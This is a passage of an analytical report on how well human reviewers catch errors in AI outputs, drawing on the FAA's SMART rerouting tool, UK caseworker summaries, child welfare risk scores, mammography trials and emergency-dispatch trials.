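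By number of flights, the trial was also a light test of the specialists who checked its recommendations, with 180 reroutes over 50 days, or between three and four a day. The specialists may have examined many more proposals than that, but the published total is not evidence that they were short of time. A day of thunderstorms across several of the 22 centers would be a much harder test, since SMART would probably produce the most recommendations when controllers were busiest.

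Even if all 180 reroutes went well, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.7%, or one bad reroute in 60. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, using the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials when none has failed. The limit would be higher if many of the flights avoided the same storm, because they would not be independent tests. A perfect run would also leave open whether SMART had made no mistakes or the checkers had removed them.

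### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and the agency ordered the stop out of caution. The order lasted from around 3:54 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and airlines had diverted at least 827 flights by 7:05 p.m.

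Duffy said radar data and communication with aircraft had become inconsistent, though the FAA never lost either completely. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the agency's ageing telecommunications network. Recently installed digital equipment kept working. In CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026), unnamed sources said a network update led to a reboot, a crash and then the outage. Both explanations could be true, because a restart can overload the equipment that remains in service. On the evening of the outage, officials said the underlying cause was still under investigation.

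The timing raised suspicions about SMART. Duffy said there was "no possible way" it could have affected what happened, because it had no connection to STARS or ERAM. That would not by itself rule SMART out, because the fault was in the network rather than in either of those systems, and a program that handles 200 data streams could in principle overload a network it shares with other equipment. ASI's broader denial covered SMART, its other products and its "integration with FAA and ATC". The FAA later ruled SMART out, and no published evidence links it to the fault.

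If the FAA switched SMART off, controllers would carry on with radar, radio and their conventional software, all of which need a working network. A telecommunications failure therefore matters for this fallback, although it is not evidence that people checked AI recommendations badly. On 13 November the FAA had to use a cruder fallback and keep aircraft on the ground until it could rely on its equipment again. This protected passengers but caused a great deal of disruption.

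### The dispute in Congress

The day after the launch, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reported a complaint from the controllers who would receive the recommendations. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in the system's design, testing or implementation. Controllers know which routes look clear on a map but cause trouble in practice. Leaving them out makes it more likely that such routes will reach local facilities, where somebody has to notice the problem under time pressure.

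On 9 October a group of House members led by April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wanted to see its safety evaluations, including how it would perform in severe weather or equipment outages, and to know what training staff had received. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, also reports that they asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. They also asked how much weight controllers should give a recommendation, and whether the FAA records which ones its staff accept or override.

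House Democrats followed on 13 October by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, for an audit. They wrote that frontline safety staff had apparently been given "little to no input" into SMART's development and had received limited training. They also worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to language models inventing facts. The FAA's public descriptions do not make clear whether SMART contains a language model, but a model that only predicts traffic can also make believable errors, such as predicting a gap in the storms that never opens.

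The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before national deployment. Ninety days from the launch would have been 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART 40 days before that. Early results may have persuaded the agency, or it may be continuing the evaluation during national use. Either could be defensible, but outsiders cannot judge the decision without knowing what results the FAA required before expanding.

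Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote again on 24 November. They said they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. Ryan reports that they asked what data the agency had used and how air traffic control would continue if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

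In public, the government has mostly explained who has authority over decisions. The Transportation Department says that SMART provides recommendations to FAA personnel, who decide whether to implement them, and that it neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. This answers the fear that an AI is directing flights, but not the lawmakers' main questions, because people with full authority to reject a recommendation may lack the time, training or information to recognise a bad one. ASI's published reply concerned only the ground stop.

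The letters came from the opposition party, and neither the complaints about training nor the reports of retaliation prove that SMART is unsafe. But most of the questions have factual answers, and the FAA could settle many of them by publishing its test results and its instructions to staff.

### What it would take to judge the checkers

Judging the checkers would require records from each stage of the process. Very few appear to be public.

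| Evidence | What it would show | Public by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of SMART's proposals that specialists discard or change | How much the first check filters | No |
| Share that the command center holds back | Whether it reviews recommendations or only forwards them | No |
| Share that local facilities decline | How often the last check changes the result | Atlanta area only: 50 of 58 accepted, according to Delta |
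| Reasons for each rejection | Whether people are catching errors or declining for other reasons, such as workload | No |
| Time spent on each recommendation | Whether checkers could have examined the evidence | No |
| Accepted recommendations that turned out badly | Errors that every checker missed | No |
| Serious congestion that SMART did not predict | Problems that checkers had no prompt to look for | No |
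| Flights rerouted, time and fuel saved | Benefits of the recommendations that people accepted | Yes, as averages |

Rejection rates would be the easiest of these to publish but also the easiest to misread, because a facility might decline good recommendations when its controllers are too busy to arrange new routes. It would help to record a reason for each decision and to check afterwards whether the predicted storm or congestion appeared. The FAA could do this check for both declined and accepted recommendations.

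Figures for time per recommendation need similar care. If five specialists handle 60 proposals an hour, each proposal gets five minutes of one person's time on average. That might be enough to compare a route with the weather radar, but not to work out how it would affect traffic in three neighboring centers. An average would also hide the busiest hours, so the FAA should report those separately.

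A more direct test would give specialists and facility staff simulated recommendations, some with known faults, and count how many of the faulty ones they reject. Some faults should be obvious, such as a route through closed airspace, and others hard to notice, such as an outdated wind forecast. The FAA would get a detection rate and a false rejection rate without putting any flight at risk. It could then repeat the test at the pace of a stormy afternoon, and run it separately for the specialists, the command center and the local facilities to show where errors get through.

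## How do caseworkers check AI summaries and risk scores?

A caseworker who doubts an AI summary has to go back to the file, while a specialist can check SMART's routes against the weather forecast.

Suppose page 41 of a 60-page file contains a colleague's statement that a care worker locked a resident in a room. If the summary names the wrong care worker or adds a second incident that never happened, the checker has a specific sentence to check against the file. If the summary omits the statement, the checker can find the omission only by reading page 41, and since they don't know which page matters, they have to read all 60.

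Reading the whole file to check a summary can use up all the time the summary was supposed to save. If the file takes an hour to read and the summary takes five minutes, a caseworker who reads both spends five minutes more than before, unless the summary makes the file quicker to read. A caseworker who reads only the passages the summary cites might need 20 minutes to check everything it includes, but would not find out whether it left anything out.

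A risk score is less likely than a summary to replace the case file. A score of 14 out of 20 doesn't describe what happened to a child, so anyone who needs to know still has to look at the file. Analysts can also test risk scores by comparing thousands of them with later events. Summaries are harder to test because two careful readers may disagree about whether a fact was important enough to include.

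### AI summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of almost 110,000 people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Cases arrive as referrals, which some employers are legally required to make. In October 2026, DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

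The tool uses three ready-made models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B captions the images in a file. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can search for passages with related meanings. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B then writes the summary from the passages found. The tool produces a PDF in which each point cites its source document.

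The AI summary is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens a case at triage, the first look at a referral. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision themselves. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. If triage is their whole job, they have about two hours per case. That should be enough time to read many files in full, so the current workload does not force them to rely on the summary.

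DBS lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies include training, "mandatory review of source material" and quality checks on a sample of cases. It also lists inaccuracies and omissions as risks, and uses two automated checks against them. One tests whether each statement follows logically from the evidence, and the other whether it stays close to the passages the search retrieved.

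As Illingworth points out, neither check tests whether the search retrieved the right passages. If the search misses page 41, the summary can still agree with everything the writing model received. It will then pass both checks, and every citation will lead to the correct document.

DBS has published no accuracy figure for the tool. It tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then on about 140 real cases. Even if the testers found no serious omissions in the real cases, the true rate of serious omissions could plausibly be as high as 2.1%, by the same rule of thumb as for SMART's reroutes. At 1,200 cases a month, about 26 would have a serious omission.

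Before DBS bars anyone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so anyone wrongly accused in the summary has a chance to object. But if the summary omits an allegation and the caseworker closes the case, the person accused has no reason to complain. The quality checks therefore need to include closed cases, and the checkers have to read the whole file without starting from the summary.

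DBS already prefers original evidence to summaries from employers. Its *How to make a good quality barring referral* asks for first-hand witness statements, "not summary".

### A measured error rate, from asylum interviews

The UK Home Office piloted an AI tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. It found that 9% of the summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot, so its other results describe officials working with summaries that had already passed a check.

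All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. The Home Office later checked 203 live summaries and 45 (22%) failed, as Illingworth reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a wrong date to a missing account of torture. Neither the 9% nor the 22% measures how many faulty summaries the deciding officials noticed themselves.

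Open Rights Group also found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Claimants would be well placed to check the summaries because they know what they said in their interviews. They may correct the interview record, but they never see the summary.

### Notes of social workers' meetings

Social workers are better placed to check AI notes than DBS caseworkers because they attended the meetings being summarised. Their tools record a conversation and produce a transcript, a summary or a draft of an official document. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 85 UK local authorities were using such tools in social care by early 2026. In November the government published guidance to encourage wider use of AI in social care.

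To study how the tools work in practice, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Many said the tools saved time, but the institute also warned of inaccuracies that could misrepresent people in official documents. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

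A false warning like that should be easy to catch, because the social worker knows the person didn't say it. If it still reached the record, someone probably read the draft too quickly or not at all. Omissions are harder to catch, even for someone who was there. After a week and ten more visits, a social worker may not remember a child's passing remark, and a fluent draft without it can seem complete.

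The interviewees generally took full responsibility for the notes, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of what having a "human in the loop" meant varied widely, according to a passage of the report quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Reviews might therefore range from a careful comparison with the social worker's own notes to a glance at the spelling. Eichler (2026) adds in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils' own evaluations have focused on efficiency. Interviews cannot supply an error rate either, because people can only report the mistakes they noticed.

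Other people who use the notes, such as a new social worker or a judge, don't have the advantage of having been there. They have only the document, unless the council has kept the recording.

### Testing a language model on case notes

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's reading of child welfare notes with a person's in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. They worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system so long. The agency supplied 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases had closed. Most families also had a service plan listing activities, such as a parent learning to control their anger.

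The researchers chose 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They gave Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on a local computer, one note and one activity at a time. The model summarised the note, then used its summary to answer whether the family was making progress on the activity. The first author read and judged all 6,031 notes by hand, consulting two co-authors from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

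| Length of case | Agreement with the hand labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 days or more | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

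The agreement score is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. In the cases of 233 to 387 days, the model and the researcher agreed on 73% of notes, but they would have agreed on about 54% by chance.

No caseworkers checked the model's answers, so the study measures the model's errors but not how well people catch them. If an agency used the model to choose which notes a caseworker reads, the caseworker could skip any irrelevant notes it selected but would never see the relevant notes it missed. In an average file of 73 notes, with half of them relevant, the model would miss about five.

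Some of the mistakes came from jargon. One note described a client as being in a hospital, identified only by an acronym, and having been "put on a Form 1". The model did not connect this with the client's mental health plan. Other mistakes occurred because the researchers had removed names, so the model could not tell which parent a note was about. A larger model with the full names would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

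An agency has to decide what counts as progress before anyone can calculate what share of a model's errors the people checking it catch, and better models will not settle that question. In one case, the plan was for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Co-authors from the agency thought managers might call this irrelevant to the plan, but also saw an argument for counting it as progress.

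The plans also went out of date. In the longest cases, notes increasingly dealt with new problems that the plan did not mention, such as a parent's drug use or arrest. Even an accurate summary of progress against the plan would then leave out these problems, which the caseworker most needed to know about.

### The fault in the Allegheny screening tool

Child protection agencies were using risk scores well before language models became common. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave a screening tool to the call screeners who decide which child abuse hotline reports the county should investigate. The tool used the county's data to predict whether a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. It showed the highest result for any child in the family as a score from 1 to 20. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, and screeners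 then needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

Some of the scores were wrong because a fault made certain database queries return zero, as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at what the screeners had done. Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account and could open the county's records on the family, which were still correct and included its earlier contact with child welfare and any criminal history.

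Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those where the recalculated score showed that the flag was a mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and somewhat under 34% of the right ones. If the recalculated score is correct, these are the detection rate and the false rejection rate, respectively. The screeners could tell wrong flags from right ones, but not very well.

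Caseworkers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later events supported these choices. Among the families investigated in this range, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

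Screeners investigated about the same share of families who should have had a mandatory flag, whatever score the tool displayed. That share had risen from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. If a low score did not change how often screeners investigated these families, the displayed scores cannot fully explain the rise. The tool may also have changed what screeners looked for in the records.

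The screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. Someone who forms their own view from the call and the record will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without suspecting a fault, which is close to an independent check. Skitka's students also had accurate information but followed most of the wrong instructions. Unlike the students, the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would do as well. They also suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. An AI summary could also discourage caseworkers from opening those records.

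Researchers could not ethically plant false scores in real reports of child abuse. In a simulation, staff know that their mistakes will not harm a child, and they may expect some scores to be false. The Allegheny fault showed how trained staff responded to false scores in real cases, under ordinary workloads and supervision.

But nobody controlled which scores were wrong or by how much, and most were correct or nearly so. The recalculated score is also a prediction, whereas an experimenter who plants an error knows the right answer. The data do not record which documents the screeners opened or why they disagreed with a score. When screeners declined to investigate, the county might never have learned whether a child was harmed.

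### Later studies of screening tools

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the Allegheny screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. It calculates that the tool alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The screeners, using the tool, sent 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap may have narrowed partly because of the cut-off the researchers chose, since the tool alone would have sent far more children for investigation overall.

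Their accuracy results were less stable. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone made the correct decision for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

A randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county avoided part of this problem by measuring what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of about five child protection workers see the scores for randomly chosen families. The teams could ignore the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate a larger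 share of families.

The teams considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. Their written notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the tool decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

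The trial measured the benefit of the whole arrangement, not how many wrong scores the teams caught. But the teams had a good chance of noticing a score that did not fit the family, because they went through the evidence together whether or not they had a score. For each report, one member typically looked up the family's records while another wrote down the main points.

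## What have trials in cancer screening and emergency calls found?

Unlike child protection agencies, breast screening services usually find out about their mistakes. Biopsies settle most suspicious results, and many missed tumours grow until the woman or her doctor notices them. Ambulance services also usually learn what was wrong with a patient soon after the call. Researchers in both fields have therefore been able to test AI on real cases and measure the results.

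### Two readers for every mammogram

In Germany's screening programme, radiographers take two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan, and possibly a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 461,818 women. Of every 1,000 screened, about 118 had their case discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and six had cancer.

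Double reading, in which one person independently checks another, found only about 70 to 72% of cancers in Germany between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some are invisible at the time of screening, while others are visible in hindsight.

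Finding a few cancers also takes a lot of work. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Xinhua news agency that the UK screens about 2.1 million women a year and that fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

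### Where the AI comes in

Researchers have tried adding AI to double reading at several points. The arrangements differ most in what happens when the AI misses a cancer.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Radiologists who read the images | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Scores each examination for risk | One for lower scores, two for the highest | Only one radiologist has a chance to find it |
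| Replacing a reader | Takes the place of the second radiologist | One | Only one radiologist has a chance to find it |
| Third reader | Adds its own result to double reading | Two | Both radiologists can still find it |
| Safety net | Warns a radiologist who has called a suspicious examination normal | Two | No warning appears, but both can still find it |

The ScreenTrustCAD study tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women. The study also tested AI as a third reader. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any examination it scored above a set risk level went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

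Other results on replacing a reader with AI come from simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Replacing the second reader with the system would have cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram as suspicious needed to be reset.

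### Sweden's MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of sorting within Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

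Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). The table combines them with the trial's earlier results.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
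| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled, among the first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. That is about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so roughly one examination in eight went to two radiologists.

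The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is an important test because it should fall if screening with AI catches dangerous tumours earlier. Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help anyone, since some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding and treating these tumours is called overdiagnosis.

Women screened with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers, with about 82 women affected compared with 93. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show that AI was unlikely to increase them by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Lund University's press release *AI support in breast cancer screening* simply says that there were fewer cases, which goes further than the evidence.

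Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. The next screening might have found them at a later stage, in which case the women benefited, or they might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but even a small invasive cancer can turn out never to cause harm. Results from the women's next screenings would help settle the question.

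The rise in sensitivity calls for the same caution, because finding more harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

Even so, the trial is good evidence that a service can use AI to cut radiologists' reading by almost half without making screening worse, at least with this software in this programme. It is weaker evidence about how well a single radiologist makes up for the AI's mistakes. *Performance across different versions* tested MASAI's version of the software on past examinations, and it gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13% would have gone to one radiologist, who could have seen the AI's lower scores. A newer version gave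 a score of 10 to 93.5% of these cancers.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered more than four times as many women and tested software with a safety-net alert. It ran from July 2021 to February 2023 at 12 sites with 119 radiologists. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company, some of whose staff co-wrote the study. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it classed as highly suspicious, it showed an alert only if a radiologist read the images and called the examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

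Radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI software or their usual software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups, 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

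More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never spread. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI. Figures on interval cancers might ease that concern, but the 2025 paper does not include them.

PRAIM also cannot show how much work the AI saved, because the researchers could time radiologists only when they used the AI software. With it, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with no tag and 99 seconds on one in the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the examinations tagged normal, reading would fall by 57% and radiologists would still find 16.7% more cancers than the control group, but no radiologist in the study worked that way.

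### Why random assignment matters

Radiologists in PRAIM could choose their software, which nearly invalidated the study's comparison. They could see in the worklist which examinations were tagged as normal before opening them. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult images. As a result, the control group contained a disproportionately large share of the cancers.

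In the study, radiologists found 14.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations without a normal tag and 0.2 per 1,000 with one. Even if the AI had made no difference to how anyone read an image, the control group would have had about 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women than the AI group, because fewer of its examinations had the tag. That distortion is almost as large as the benefit the study reports, but it works in the opposite direction.

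The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the tag and the pair of radiologists. Before the correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the other group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. After it, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the other group's. The researchers also tested the method on a pretend intervention and found almost no effect, as they should have.

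This is careful work, but researchers can correct only for what they recorded. If radiologists also switched software because an image looked difficult, the correction could miss it. In MASAI, women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Differences between the groups in age, tumour size or anything else, recorded or not, could therefore arise only by chance, which the confidence intervals allow for. This makes MASAI stronger evidence that the AI caused the difference. PRAIM has the advantage of showing AI in routine use by many radiologists, with equipment from five manufacturers.

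A large UK trial, EDITH, has no results yet. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to Zhang. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* describes a plan to include 660,000 women at 30 screening centres. Some will have standard double reading. For others, the AI will either look for cancers after an NHS expert has read the images or first sort the images into high and low risk. The trial should allow a comparison of AI as a safety net with AI as a sorting tool in the same programme. A human expert will read every image, and people will settle any disagreements. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

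### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

During an emergency call, a dispatcher has only seconds to check an AI's output. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, send help and explain how to start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether AI alerts would help. The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, so its technology is old, but it remains one of the clearest examples of an accurate model that made little difference.

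The model analysed each call as it happened and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for cardiac arrests. The model identified 85.0% of these, and dispatchers identified 77.5%.

When the model suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The researchers then compared the 654 eligible calls in which the patient actually had a cardiac arrest.

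| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alert came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest, but they recognised it no sooner than dispatchers who saw no alert.

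Part of the explanation is that the alerts could not have helped much. The trial included only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, and these were evidently easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of them, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but recognition could have improved by at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. The result is compatible with a real benefit of several points that the trial was too small to confirm.

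Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Cardiac arrests are rare, so although the model correctly cleared 97.4% of the other calls, the remaining 2.6% of about 168,000 calls produced more than 4,300 false alerts, against roughly 940 correct ones. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no explanation of its predictions, so nothing in the alert itself helped a dispatcher tell whether it was correct. Dispatchers probably had to keep questioning the caller, as they would have done without an alert.

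Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if all the alerts had appeared and they had followed every one. The service would have had to send 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Many services might accept that if they had ambulances to spare, but that is a decision for managers to make in advance, since a dispatcher can hardly be expected to work it out during a call.

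Recognizing cardiac arrest was also only one step towards saving the patient. Even in the group with alerts, dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions in fewer than two-thirds of the calls. An alert that only flags cardiac arrest does not help a caller who cannot move the patient onto the floor.

### Newer evidence from emergency dispatch

A more recent trial in Sweden had more success in changing dispatchers' decisions. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. On a random selection of these occasions, a machine learning tool showed dispatchers which patient it rated most at risk. The rating was based on details such as the patient's age, the answers to standard questions and the call nurse's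 notes.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, were worst when crews later measured them. Dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing a patient at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the task was hard for both people and software.

Dispatchers chose the patient the tool recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see its recommendation and 54.0% of the time when it was hidden, so the advice clearly affected their choices. It had more influence than the alerts in Copenhagen, probably because dispatchers requested it by pressing a button when they had to make a choice, and because following it did not require an extra ambulance.

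The improvement is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 occasions, and acknowledge that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing data could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the random draw when it did not give them the tool's advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) rate the trial at high risk of bias in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*.

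Their review covered studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, the Danish one and the Swedish one. Most of the other studies developed a model and tested it on past calls, but none of these 11 tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on call transcripts and medical records from Bergen, Norway. It identified 81.0% of strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of other calls. It also recognised nine of 14 strokes that the operators had missed, which is promising, though 14 cases are very few. The study used past calls and no operator saw the model's output, so the results give little evidence of how an alert would work in practice.

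Strokes made up 23% of the calls in that study but are much rarer in practice. Bergen handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and in 2018 and 2019 its operators were the first to assess roughly 415 stroke patients a year. At those rates, the model would raise about 11,700 alerts a year, of which about 340, or one in 35, would be for strokes. Iversen and colleagues have not yet adjusted the alert threshold for use in a call centre. With a higher threshold, the model would raise fewer false alerts but miss more strokes.

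### How often did people catch a wrong output?

Like the randomised trial in child protection, these studies mostly measure how well people and AI perform together, which can improve even if people catch few of the AI's mistakes.

PRAIM comes closest to giving a detection rate, because it recorded what happened to each safety net alert.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI identified the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
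| Alert appeared because the radiologist had called it normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

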